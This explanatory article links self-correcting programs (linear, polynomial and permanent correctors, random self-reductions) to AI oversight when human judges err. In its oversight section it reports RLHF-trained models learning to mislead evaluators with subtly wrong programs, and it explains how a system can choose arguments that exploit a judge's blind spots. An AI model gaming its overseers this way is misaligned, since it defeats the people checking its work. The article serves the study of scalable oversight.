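# Self-correcting programs and AI oversight with wrong human judgments

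## Human judgments as an unreliable component

In computer science, self-correction is a way of getting the right answer on every input from a program that is wrong on some of them. Computer scientists have known since about 1990 how to do this for certain kinds of problem, even without knowing where the program goes wrong, as long as it rarely does. AI oversight, the work of training AI systems to behave well and checking that they do, depends on a human judge who is also often right and sometimes wrong, and nobody knows exactly which judgments are wrong. Self-correction methods would be very useful if they also worked on the judge's errors, but finding out whether they do requires a fairly exact account of what the judge does.

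### How human judgments get into AI systems

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to give answers that people want. The best-known method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) breaks into three steps. People rate a collection of the model's outputs. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model, which is used in place of human raters because people are too slow and expensive to rate everything. What the developers want, such as a correct program, can differ from what a hurried person approves of, and training targets both only indirectly, through the reward model's score. A habit that leads people to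 approve of bad work can therefore pass into the reward model and then into the trained system.

Human ratings are no longer the only training signal. An outline from the alignment team at the AI company Anthropic combines human preference data with model-generated preferences and outcome-based rewards, with audits at several points. Language models have also taken over much of the checking, because human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale, as *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) notes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the labels these models produce as potentially brittle or exploitable. AI judges are also still measured against human labels. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI systems that write research reports, ten PhD-level annotators labelled 3,695 items, and the researchers compared three AI judges against those labels. If the annotators shared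 a mistake, an AI judge that avoided it would score lower for it.

Human judgment gets worse as the outputs get harder to judge. People have limited time and attention, and they fall back on shortcuts. Psychologists have catalogued many of these. For example, people let an irrelevant number skew an estimate, or they stop searching at the first answer that seems good enough. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that the same biases distort the feedback that developers use in training.

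Training can make the judge's job even harder. Wen and colleagues gave students with programming experience ten minutes to decide whether a program from a language model was correct. The students were wrong on 31.3% of programs before the model went through RLHF and on 45.7% afterwards. The judges came from the same group both times, and their error rate rose because the programs had changed. Their approval rate also rose by 14.3 percentage points, though the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The model had learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed the tests the students thought of. The models were small and the time limit was tight, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems.

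In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Checking whether a proof is valid is a crisp task. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgment on them is systematically flawed, and the researchers put much of scientific research in this group, such as working out what an experiment implies. Other fuzzy tasks are easy for people to judge, such as whether a photograph shows a bus.

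Experts often disagree when they compare research reports. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 independently judged each of 5,651 pairwise comparisons of AI-written reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time on average, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.412, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The *DRBench Pro* annotators, who marked only whether a report contained one particular piece of knowledge, reached a kappa of 0.841. This is some reason to hope that people do better when a big judgment is broken into small ones. The evidence is limited, though, because checking that a report contains a statement is easier than checking that an inference holds, and two people who agree can both be wrong.

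### Scalable oversight and debate

Scalable oversight, roughly as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it in its *Cognitive Science* agenda, is the problem of correctly rewarding the behaviour developers want from an AI system when people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour. Most proposed methods try to reduce a hard judgment to easier ones that people can make reliably. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of an AI system learning to write legal contracts. Every passage of a contract has to be right, but paying someone to read a long contract carefully would be far too expensive for a single training label. A scalable method would get the label from a few human judgments. Besides cost, Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists noise, as when experts disagree about a hard problem, and systematic mistakes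 by the overseers.

Debate is one such method, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, each tries to expose the flaws in the other's case, and a judge picks the winner. In many versions the debaters narrow the dispute to a small point that the judge can settle. The judge therefore never has to solve the whole problem, an advantage that *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) emphasises. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider debate as a remedy for the weakening of ordinary human feedback once AI systems match or exceed people at most tasks. Proponents hope that the honest debater will win, because it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. This depends on the judge as well as the debaters. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026),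 in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative styles of argument shifted people's verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### The judge as an oracle

Theorists use the word oracle for a component that a procedure can question but cannot look inside. In a 2025 post, Irving and his colleagues at UK AISI model the human judge this way:

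H: X → ΔY

X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. Asking the judge a question x draws one answer from the distribution H(x), so asking the same question again can give a different answer. H is best read as the whole judging process, including the pool of people, their instructions, their tools and their time limit, so doubling the time limit gives a different H.

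Suppose an AI system has written a research report on whether a new insecticide harms honeybees. The report has 400 steps, including facts from the literature, calculations and inferences. A question x is one step together with its context, and the possible answers are "sound" and "unsound". If nine out of ten judges from the pool would call a step "sound", H(x) puts 90% on "sound" and 10% on "unsound".

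An answer can be wrong only if there is a right one. UK AISI's agenda assumes that an output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it yet. This assumption is harmless for a calculation, but some people will reject it for a judgment such as "this field study is relevant to commercial hives". If we accept it, we can write the right answer as f(x).

The bad set, B, is the set of questions on which the judge's usual answer, meaning the most probable answer under H(x), differs from f(x). How much B matters depends on how often its questions come up. That requires a question distribution μ, which gives each question a probability. In the example, μ might describe steps from the kind of research report that judges ordinarily see. The error rate is the probability that a question from μ lands in the bad set, and ε is the limit on it:

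Pr(x ∈ B) ≤ ε, where x is drawn from μ.

The assumption is that the judge is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from μ, and that nobody knows which ones. UK AISI proposes this as a candidate for a reasonable assumption about people. Not knowing which judgments are wrong matters as much as the bound on how many are, because developers could work around errors they knew about. If they knew that their judges were bad at survival statistics, for example, they could send steps that involve them to a statistician. The assumption covers the errors that remain after all such repairs.

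An error rate is only meaningful relative to a distribution μ over questions, and there are at least two candidates for μ. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally get. Another is the distribution that arises once trained AI systems decide which questions reach the judge. UK AISI warns that the two could differ so much that most of what the judge sees falls inside the small fraction of natural questions that people get wrong. Suppose the error rate ε is 1% on the natural distribution. If no question is more than ten times as likely under the new distribution as under the natural one, the error rate can rise to at most 10%. Without a limit of this kind, it can rise to 100% even if the judge stays the same.

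### Which errors, and how the judge meets them

Suppose one step in the honeybee report reads "31 of the 412 colonies died, or 7.5%". A judge misreads 412 as 142 and marks the step unsound. Another judge, or the same one asked again later, would get it right. This is random error, which varies independently each time someone asks, so taking the majority of several answers will usually remove it. Another step infers that the insecticide is safe because exposed colonies survived as well as unexposed ones, although beekeepers had already moved their weakest colonies away from the sprayed fields. Most judges miss this flaw, even on a second reading. This is systematic error, and it is what puts a question in the bad set. A perfectly consistent judge can therefore have a large bad set, while a judge who errs at random on 40% of answers to every question has an empty one, because that judge's usual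 answer is always right.

More judges or more effort may not help with a systematic error. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Polling a hundred more of them would have produced a larger majority for the aether. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries for debates help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify error when jurors share a bias. Research doesn't always correct a systematic error either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people grew more confident in an AI system's answers after looking things up online, even when the answers were wrong. Whether an error is systematic or random depends on what H is. One judge's private superstition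 about beekeeping is systematic if H is that judge alone, but close to random if H picks a new judge from a large pool each time.

A low average error rate does not guarantee a correct result in a particular case. If the error rate is 1% and the 400 steps are independent draws from μ, about four of them will be in the bad set, and only about 2% of such reports will have none. A wrong verdict on a detail about hive construction does little harm, but a wrong verdict on a step that the conclusion depends on undermines the conclusion. Average-case correctness limits how often mistakes occur under μ, while worst-case correctness requires the procedure to be right on every question, with at most a small chance of failure on each.

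Experiments with human judges nearly always measure average accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a true and a false statement about technologies such as nuclear fusion. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate, but a single adviser arguing for one answer did not improve it. Even after reading a debate, people were wrong more than four times in ten on these questions, which were outside their expertise. Carro and colleagues note that they assigned the statements their debaters argued, so the results concern the average case. The results do not show how well people would judge claims that a debater chose in order to fool them.

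The last distinction is between errors that happen by accident and errors that someone seeks out. An AI system that writes its honeybee report without regard to the judge will hit the bad set about as often as μ predicts. Suppose instead that the system has 300 different ways to argue for the same false conclusion, and each has an independent 1% chance of resting on a flaw that the judge will miss. The chance that at least one of them gets through is about 95%. The judge's error rate is still 1%, but the system, or the process that trains it, can try many arguments and keep the one that works.

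Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval concentrates a system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, because training corrects the ones they do catch. This can happen without anyone intending it, but a more capable system might also do it knowingly. Anthropic compares this to a student who is tested by a less intelligent teacher and learns to write answers that get high marks, even when the student knows they are flawed. In a separate agenda, UK AISI applies the point to mathematical guarantees. Guarantees in learning theory usually give a success rate of 1 − ε and treat the failures as scattered at random over the data. In the worst case for safety, an AI system can choose where the failures fall. An average-case guarantee depends on the assumption that nobody is choosing, while a worst-case guarantee would hold even against such a system.

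### What a self-corrector for judges would have to do

A self-corrector starts with a program P that is supposed to compute a function f and is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of inputs drawn from μ. Given any input x, it runs P on several other, random-looking inputs and combines the answers. The result equals f(x) with high probability for every x. This turns average-case correctness into worst-case correctness, even when P makes the same mistakes every time and an adversary chose x.

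The judge H now takes the place of P. The question is whether an oversight procedure can judge any step of the honeybee report correctly with high probability, even a step that an AI system chose because judges get it wrong. The procedure may ask H a modest number of questions, and it may assume only that H is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from μ. A less demanding goal would be to reach the right verdict on the report as a whole while still misjudging some of the steps. Asking H directly about a step is not enough for the first goal. If the step is in the bad set, repeating the question only makes the wrong answer look more certain, so the procedure would have to reach the right answer through other questions.

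## How a program that is wrong on some inputs can be corrected

The idea of reaching an answer through other questions comes from work on buggy software. A programmer can try to prove that a program P computes a function f, but such a proof is nearly always far more complex than the program (Warmbrand, 2003, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*). The programmer can also write a second program and compare the two, but a mistake in the first is likely to appear in the second as well. In the late 1980s, computer scientists began using P's own answers on many random inputs to judge how far to trust it. For some functions, these answers are also enough to correct a wrong one.

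### Checkers, testers and correctors

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced the program checker, which decides whether to accept a program P's answer on a given input x and may run P on other inputs to do so. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, state the guarantee that the checker accepts P(x) with probability at least 2/3 if P is right on every input, and rejects it with probability at least 2/3 if P(x) is wrong. Running the checker several times and taking the majority verdict pushes both probabilities close to 1. The guarantee does not cover a program that is right on x but wrong on some other input, so a checker may reject a correct answer. A checker also does not supply the correct answer when it rejects a wrong one.

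Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, added the self-tester and the self-corrector. A self-tester estimates how often P is wrong on inputs from a distribution μ. With high probability, it passes P if the error rate is at most ε₁ and fails P if the error rate is at least a higher threshold, ε₂. Between the two thresholds, it may do either. Their tester for multiplication modulo a number, for example, has thresholds of 1/864 and 1/16. If P's error rate is at most ε, the self-corrector gives the correct answer for each input with probability at least 1 − β, where the user chooses β. Trevisan (2004), in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, describes using the two together. The tester rejects programs with too many errors, and the corrector makes the remaining ones reliable.

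A tester and a corrector with matching thresholds also make a checker. The checker runs the tester and rejects P(x) if P fails. Otherwise it runs the corrector on x and accepts P(x) only if the two answers match. If P(x) is wrong, then either P is wrong so often that it fails the test, or the corrector returns the right answer, which differs from P(x).

Mori and Itoh prove that a function can have a checker but no self-corrector, assuming that one-way permutations exist. These are ways of scrambling strings of n bits that are easy to compute and hard to undo. The inputs to their function are triples of n-bit strings (y, p, z). If z contains a 1 anywhere, the right answer is 0. If z is all zeros, the right answer is a bit that depends on what y was before scrambling. Consider a program that returns 0 if z contains a 1, and 1 if z is all zeros. It is wrong on fewer than one in 2ⁿ inputs, which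 for n = 100 is less than one in 10³⁰. A self-corrector that worked with this program could easily unscramble y, because the program itself is trivial to compute. That would contradict the assumption, so no such self-corrector exists. The hard inputs are so rare that a program could get all of them wrong and still have a tiny error rate, and the answers to the easy inputs carry no information about the answers to the hard ones.

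A corrector would be pointless if it computed f(x) on its own, so Warmbrand requires it to be different, meaning faster than any correct program for f, not counting the time spent on calls to P. It must also be efficient, meaning its total running time, including those calls, is within a constant factor of P's.

### Correcting a linear function

The simplest functions to correct are linear ones, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. An example is multiplication by 37 modulo 101, where the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 100 and every sum or product is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. In this example and the ones that follow, μ is the uniform distribution, which makes every input equally likely. The corrector for a linear function has three steps:

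1. Pick r uniformly at random from all the inputs.
2. Run P on x + r and on r, and compute P(x + r) − P(r).
3. Repeat with a fresh r each time, and return the most common result.

If both answers in a trial are right, the trial gives f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x) + f(r) − f(r) = f(x). Suppose P always returns 34 on input 20, where the right answer is 33. If the corrector picks r = 58, it runs P on 78 and 58. If P is right on both, it returns 58 and 25, and the corrector gets 58 − 25 = 33. The corrector never runs P on 20, so P's error on that input doesn't affect the result.

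The proof relies on each of the two queries being uniformly random. The query r is chosen that way, and x + r is also uniform because, for any input a, exactly one choice of r, namely a − x, makes x + r equal to a. P is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs, so P(r) and P(x + r) are each wrong with probability at most ε. A trial can go wrong only if at least one of these answers is wrong, which has probability at most ε + ε = 2ε. This bound holds even though the two queries depend on each other, since their difference is always x, because adding the probabilities doesn't require independence.

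Taking the majority helps only if each trial is more likely to be right than wrong, which requires 2ε < 1/2, or ε < 1/4. With ε = 5%, a trial errs at most 10% of the time. A majority of 11 trials is wrong only if at least six of them err, which happens at most about 0.03% of the time. The corrector needs far more trials when ε is closer to 1/4. With ε = 20%, a trial may err 40% of the time, and a majority of 11 trials can then be wrong 25% of the time. Reducing that to 0.03% takes nearly 300 trials. If ε is below 1/4 by an amount c, the number of trials grows like 1/c² (Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu, 2026, *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems*).

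The corrector relies only on f being linear and never finds out what f is. According to the lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, learning f would take many more calls to P, whereas the number of calls needed to correct one answer depends only on how sure the user wants to be.

Multiplying two variable numbers works in a similar way. To find x·y modulo R, the corrector randomly splits x into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, then adds P's answers for the four products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂. Each of the four pairs is uniformly random, so if P is wrong on at most 1/16 of pairs, all four answers are right with probability at least 3/4. Warmbrand gives the number of trials as 12 ln(1/β), so a failure probability of one in a thousand takes 83 trials, or 332 calls to P. By the same addition of probabilities, a trial that uses q queries, each uniformly random, fails with probability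 at most qε, so every extra query lowers the error rate that the method can tolerate.

### Correcting a polynomial

Many nonlinear functions are polynomials, meaning sums of products of the inputs. The degree d is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any one term. A well-known example is the permanent of a square matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from each row and each column gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. The permanent of a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, e) is ae + bc, which has degree 2. For an n×n matrix the degree is n, and computer scientists believe the permanent is very hard to compute when n is large. Richard Lipton found a self-corrector for it around 1990, and Trevisan traces the underlying trick to Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum.

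The corrector draws a random line through the input. The input is a point a, which is a list of numbers in a finite field, a number system such as the remainders modulo a prime in which division works. The corrector picks a random point b and considers the points a + zb for z = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Along this line, f is a polynomial in the single variable z, still of degree at most d, so d + 1 values determine it. The corrector therefore runs P on the points for z = 1, 2, …, d + 1, finds the polynomial that passes through the answers (this is called interpolation), and evaluates it at z = 0 to get f(a).

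The matrix A with rows (2, 3) and (1, 4) has permanent 2·4 + 3·1 = 11. If the random matrix B has rows (5, 7) and (9, 2), then A + B has rows (7, 10) and (10, 6) and permanent 142, which is 41 modulo 101. Modulo 101, A + 2B has permanent 15 and A + 3B has permanent 34. The permanent of A + zB is a polynomial of degree 2 in z, so interpolation gives its value at z = 0 as three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. This is 123 − 45 + 34 = 112, which is 11 modulo 101 and matches the permanent of A.

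Every query is again uniformly random because, for any z other than 0, each point of the space equals a + zb for exactly one choice of b. The corrector never runs P at a itself, where z = 0. A trial now uses d + 1 queries and fails with probability at most (d + 1)ε. If ε is at most 1/(3(d + 1)), each trial is right with probability at least 2/3, and the majority answer over enough trials is very likely to be right. For the permanent of a 20×20 matrix, d + 1 is 21, so P may be wrong on at most 1/63 of matrices, or about 1.6%. For a polynomial of degree 100, the limit is about 0.3%. The limit falls as the degree grows because a single wrong answer among the d + 1 spoils the trial.

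### Raising the tolerable error rate

The fragility goes away if the corrector queries more points than it needs. Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991) did this in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*, using methods from error-correcting codes. These codes add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can reconstruct it even if some symbols arrive wrong. The complete table of f's values is like an encoded message, and P's table of answers is like a damaged copy. A self-corrector recovers one entry of the original by reading only a few entries of the copy. Trevisan notes that this view of self-correction became common only in the late 1990s.

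Trevisan's version of the method runs P at 3d points on the random line. If fewer than d of the answers are wrong, the correct polynomial is the only one of degree d that disagrees with fewer than d of them, because any two such polynomials would agree at more than d points and so be identical. An algorithm by Berlekamp and Welch finds this polynomial quickly, without any information about which answers are wrong. Each point is wrong with probability at most ε, so the expected number of wrong answers is at most 3εd. If ε is below 1/12, that is less than d/4, and the chance of getting d or more wrong answers is below 1/4. This threshold for ε does not depend on d. For the 20×20 permanent, the tolerable error rate rises from 1.6% to about 8%.

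Peter Gemmell and Madhu Sudan raised the correctable error rate to just under 1/2 in 1992. One way to do this is to replace the line with a random curve, a + zb + z²c, where b and c are both random. On a line through a, one other point determines the rest, so the errors could be concentrated on a few lines. On the curve, any two points are independent. If the corrector queries many points, the share of wrong answers will almost always be close to ε, and decoding works as long as that share stays a little under half. This method needs more queries and a larger field to draw them from.

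The error rate that any such method can correct depends on the minimum distance, which is the smallest share of inputs on which two different functions of the given kind differ. If P is wrong on a share of inputs smaller than half the minimum distance, only one function of that kind is close enough to P to be f. Two different polynomials of degree d over a field F with |F| elements agree on at most a share d/|F| of inputs. For degree 20 and a field of about 10,000 elements, that is 0.2%, so any error rate below 49.9% leaves a single candidate. Two different linear functions from bit strings to a single bit differ on exactly half of all inputs, so the limit for them is 1/4, which the two-query corrector already reaches.

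The tolerable error rate can be much lower if the corrector can't choose its inputs freely. Suppose every input variable has to be 0 or 1 while the function's values are ordinary numbers. Adding a random r to x may then produce a 2, which isn't a legal input. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to correct linear functions under this restriction for error rates up to nearly 1/4, though it takes roughly log n queries, where n is the number of variables. *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* (2024), by the same researchers, extends the result to polynomials of degree d, for error rates up to half the minimum distance. The minimum distance here is only 1/2ᵈ. For instance, the product of d of the variables is 1 only when all of them are 1, so a program that always returns 0 is wrong on only 1/2ᵈ of inputs.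 For degree 20 the tolerable error rate is about one in two million, compared with nearly 1/2 over a large field.

| Function | Method | Calls to P per trial | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Random shift | 2 | below 1/4 |
| Multiplication modulo R | Random split of both numbers | 4 | 1/16 |
| Polynomial of degree d | Interpolation on a random line | d + 1 | about 1/(3(d + 1)) |
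| Permanent of a 20×20 matrix | Interpolation on a random line | 21 | 1/63 |
| Polynomial of degree d, large field | Decoding on a random line | 3d | below 1/12 |
| Polynomial of degree d, large field | Decoding on a random curve | many times d | just under 1/2 |
| Polynomial of degree d, inputs 0 or 1 | Method of Amireddy and colleagues | a power of log n | just under 1/2ᵈ⁺¹ |

### When the program is wrong more often than right

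If P is wrong on more than half of its inputs, it is unclear what correcting it would mean. Arora and Sudan (1997) note in *Improved low-degree testing and its applications* that if P is right on a share δ < 1/2 of inputs, on the order of 1/δ different polynomials may fit P equally well. We then can't tell from P's answers alone which of them is f.

For bit-valued linear functions, the corrector can no longer guarantee a single answer once the error rate reaches 1/4, but it can still produce a short list of candidates. If P is right on 60% of inputs, at most 25 linear functions fit it that well, by a bound in Trevisan's survey. At 50% the list becomes useless, because a program that always returns 0 agrees with every linear function on at least half of inputs. Larger fields allow much higher error rates. *Learning Polynomials with Queries* gives an algorithm that lists every linear function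 that agrees with P on slightly more than 1/|F| of inputs, where |F| is the size of the field. With a field of 101 elements, P could be wrong on almost 99% of inputs.

A corrector that returns a list of candidates is more useful if someone has to choose from the list only once. Arora and Sudan distinguish two kinds of corrector. A weak corrector returns several values for each input, one of which is right, while a strong corrector returns several programs, one of which is right on every input with high probability. They construct a strong corrector for polynomials over large enough fields. A single trusted answer on a random input would then usually be enough to identify the right program, because two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point.

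Errors are also less harmful if they follow a pattern. Ar, Lipton and colleagues, in *Reconstructing Algebraic Functions from Mixed Data*, consider a program that returns the value of one of several polynomials, switching between them arbitrarily, and returns junk on the rest of the inputs. They can recover a short list of polynomials that includes f as long as f accounts for a larger share of the answers than the junk does. If P follows f on 30% of inputs, a different polynomial on 50%, and returns junk on 20%, f will be on the list even though P is wrong 70% of the time.

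For linear problems, recent work recovers a single right answer, but only with help from outside P. Here P multiplies an input x, a list of n numbers, by a fixed matrix M, and may be right on only 1% of inputs. The inputs it gets right may have no visible pattern, but a theorem from additive combinatorics guarantees a large, regular set of inputs that can each be written in many ways as sums and differences of them. The corrector tries enough of these combinations to produce a list of candidates for Mx. To choose between two candidates, it finds a position where they differ and computes that entry directly from M.

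So this corrector has to look up entries of M, which the simple two-query corrector never needed to do. Asadi and colleagues developed the approach in 2022, and Asadi and a different group developed a version for quantum computers in 2024. Asadi and colleagues made the quantum version faster in 2026. Also in 2026, Hirahara and Shimizu found the best possible method for ordinary computers. It needs advice, meaning extra information about the matrix and the program that someone has to supply. They also proved that over small fields, any method for ordinary computers that is faster than direct multiplication needs some advice. The task gets much easier if P returns "no answer" whenever it would otherwise be wrong. An ordinary computer can then correct P quickly without advice, even if P answers only a small share of inputs, though the corrector still has to look up entries of M.

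### What the proofs rely on

All correctors for error rates below 1/2 assume that the error rate is as low as stated. For multiplication by 37, a self-tester of the kind Warmbrand describes would check the error rate with two comparisons on random inputs. If P(x + y) nearly always equals P(x) + P(y), then P is close to some linear function, and if P(z + 1) also nearly always equals P(z) + 37, that function is multiplication by 37. The proofs also use four other conditions.

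1. **A fixed function.** Neither f nor P may change while the corrector is working. Mori and Itoh assume that P is static, which means that its output depends only on the current input and not on earlier ones. Without this the linear corrector can fail completely. Each of its two queries looks random alone, but their difference is x. A program that stored the first query could subtract it from the second, recover x, and return a wrong answer whenever x was one of its targets. Every trial would then fail, although P might make no errors at all on single random inputs.

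2. **One right answer.** There has to be a definite value f(x) for the trials to agree on, and f has to belong to a known family, such as the linear functions or the polynomials of degree d. The family must also be spread out enough that only one member is close to P.

3. **Random queries that the corrector chooses.** The error rate has to hold on the distribution that the queries come from. As with questions put to a judge, the error rate can rise to cε if queries are up to c times as likely as under μ, and the threshold for the two-query corrector then falls from 1/4 to 1/(4c).

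4. **A known rule for recombining the answers.** For a linear function the rule is one subtraction, and for a polynomial it is interpolation. The rule has to be exact, and it has to be much easier to carry out than f, because the corrector carries it out without any help from P. Without such a rule, the corrector would have a collection of mostly right answers to other questions and no way to get from them to f(x).

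## Which problems can be turned into random instances of themselves

The correctors for linear functions and polynomials work because they can recover f(x) from f's values at other inputs that each look random. A function that allows this has a random self-reduction. Whether it has one depends on the function, not the program. Some of the hardest functions theorists study have one, but the problems in one important group probably don't.

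### The definition

Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, give a general definition. Let x be an input of length n and let r be a string of random coin tosses. A non-adaptive random self-reduction with k queries consists of two procedures that run in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n. One procedure produces the queries y₁, …, yₖ from x and r. The other, φ, recombines the answers:

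f(x) = φ(x, r, f(y₁), …, f(yₖ))

The reduction has to meet two conditions:

1. The equation holds for at least 3/4 of all strings r.
2. For each i, the distribution of yᵢ is the same for every x of length n.

Under the second condition, a single query reveals nothing about x except its length. Two queries together may still reveal x, as x + r and r do in the linear case. The queries don't have to be uniformly random, though they are in most examples.

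An adaptive random self-reduction asks its queries in rounds and can use earlier answers to choose later queries. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues prove in *The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions* that some functions have an adaptive reduction but no non-adaptive one. Their example is a function that is 0 for n-bit numbers below a hard-to-compute threshold and 1 from the threshold on. Binary search finds the threshold in about n queries, none of which depends on x. A non-adaptive reduction would have to guess which of the 2ⁿ numbers to query. But the second condition applies to adaptive reductions only while the answers are right, so a wrong answer can lead to later queries that reveal x.

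The definition assumes the answers come from f itself. If they instead come from a program that is wrong on each query with probability at most 1/(4k), all k answers are right with probability at least 3/4. Every random self-reduction is therefore also a self-corrector, as Bogdanov and Trevisan point out in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*. The reverse need not hold, because a self-corrector's queries may depend somewhat on x, as long as few of them are likely to fall in any one small set of inputs.

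### The discrete logarithm

The powers of 2 modulo the prime 101 include every number from 1 to 100. The discrete logarithm of one of these numbers, h, is the exponent x for which 2ˣ = h modulo 101. Computing h from x is fast, but when the prime is large, nobody knows a fast way to compute x from h on an ordinary computer. Many encryption systems depend on this difficulty.

To find the logarithm of h, the corrector picks r at random from 0 to 99, runs P on h·2ʳ, and subtracts r from the answer modulo 100. Suppose P fails on 3, whose logarithm is 69. If r = 40, then 2⁴⁰ is 36 modulo 101, and 3·36 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101, so the corrector runs P on 7. If P correctly returns 9, the corrector computes 9 − 40 = −31, which is 69 modulo 100.

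This works for the same reason as the linear corrector. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so log(h·2ʳ) = log h + r, and h·2ʳ is uniformly random just as x + r is. The linear corrector needs a second query to get f(r), but this one does not, because the logarithm of 2ʳ is r.

The corrector can also check its result by raising 2 to that power and comparing with h, so it doesn't need a majority. If P is right on only 1% of inputs, 460 tries will produce a verified answer about 99% of the time. A fast program for 1% of inputs would give a fast program for all of them. This is useful in cryptography, where keys are random, because if the problem is hard for some h, it is hard for nearly every h.

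### Hard problems that qualify

*Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists several problems that can be turned into random instances of themselves or of a related problem. Besides the discrete logarithm and the permanent, these include quadratic residuosity, which asks whether a number is a square modulo another number, and certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

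The permanent is the most far-reaching example because it is complete for #P, the class of problems that involve counting how many solutions something has. "Complete" means that every problem in the class can be translated into computing permanents. Feigenbaum and Fortnow use this to give every #P-complete function f a random self-reduction. The reduction translates an input x into permanents, applies the polynomial corrector's random line to them, and translates the resulting random matrices back into inputs for f.

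The same approach works for some classes of yes-or-no problems. Problems in PP involve deciding whether more than half of all candidate solutions work, and the permanent's reduction carries over to PP-complete problems. Problems in MOD_mP involve deciding whether the number of solutions is not a multiple of m. Only m different remainders exist, which may be too few points for interpolation, so Feigenbaum and Fortnow use a larger field whose elements are matrices of remainders.

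Random self-reductions also exist for complete sets for PSPACE (problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) and EXPTIME (problems solvable in exponential time). For any yes-or-no function f on n bits, there is a polynomial g of degree at most n that agrees with f whenever the inputs are bits. The random line works for g, but g's value at a random point is a weighted sum of f over all 2ⁿ bit strings. If f is complete for PSPACE or EXPTIME, it is powerful enough that a few well-chosen queries to it suffice to compute that sum, so the reduction can replace every query to g with queries to f.

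### Why NP-complete problems probably do not

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. In satisfiability (SAT), for example, the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true, and such an assignment is the certificate. SAT is NP-complete, as are thousands of practical problems in scheduling, routing and design. A "no" answer to SAT doesn't seem to have a short certificate.

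Feigenbaum and Fortnow prove that if any NP-complete problem had a non-adaptive random self-reduction, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse at the third level. This hierarchy extends NP by alternating "there is" and "for all". In an NP problem, we decide whether there is an a with some property. At the next level, we decide whether there is an a such that the property holds for every b, and so on. A collapse at the third level would mean that the higher levels add nothing, but most theorists believe that each level contains problems that the levels below it lack.

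The proof uses the reduction to certify "no" answers. Suppose a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a formula x is unsatisfiable.

1. The verifier generates the reduction's k queries m times, with fresh coin tosses each time, and sends them all to the prover.
2. The prover labels each query satisfiable or unsatisfiable, with a satisfying assignment for every "satisfiable".
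3. The verifier checks the assignments and recombines the answers. It accepts if every run gives "no" for x and the number of satisfiable queries is not suspiciously low.

The prover can't convince the verifier that an unsatisfiable formula is satisfiable, because it would have no satisfying assignment to show. It can lie only by calling a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, which lowers the count. The share of satisfiable formulas among the i-th queries depends only on the length of x, so someone can give the verifier these k shares in advance, once for each length, and the verifier then knows what count to expect.

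If x is satisfiable, the prover must lie at least once in each of the m runs. With k = 10, the proof uses 9,000 runs, so at least one of the ten query positions must contain 900 or more lies. The verifier tolerates a shortfall of only 600 in each position, so 900 lies go undetected only if the true count is at least 300 above its expected value. The probability of this is about one in 500 million for each position. "No" answers would therefore have checkable proofs, and earlier theorems show that the hierarchy would then collapse.

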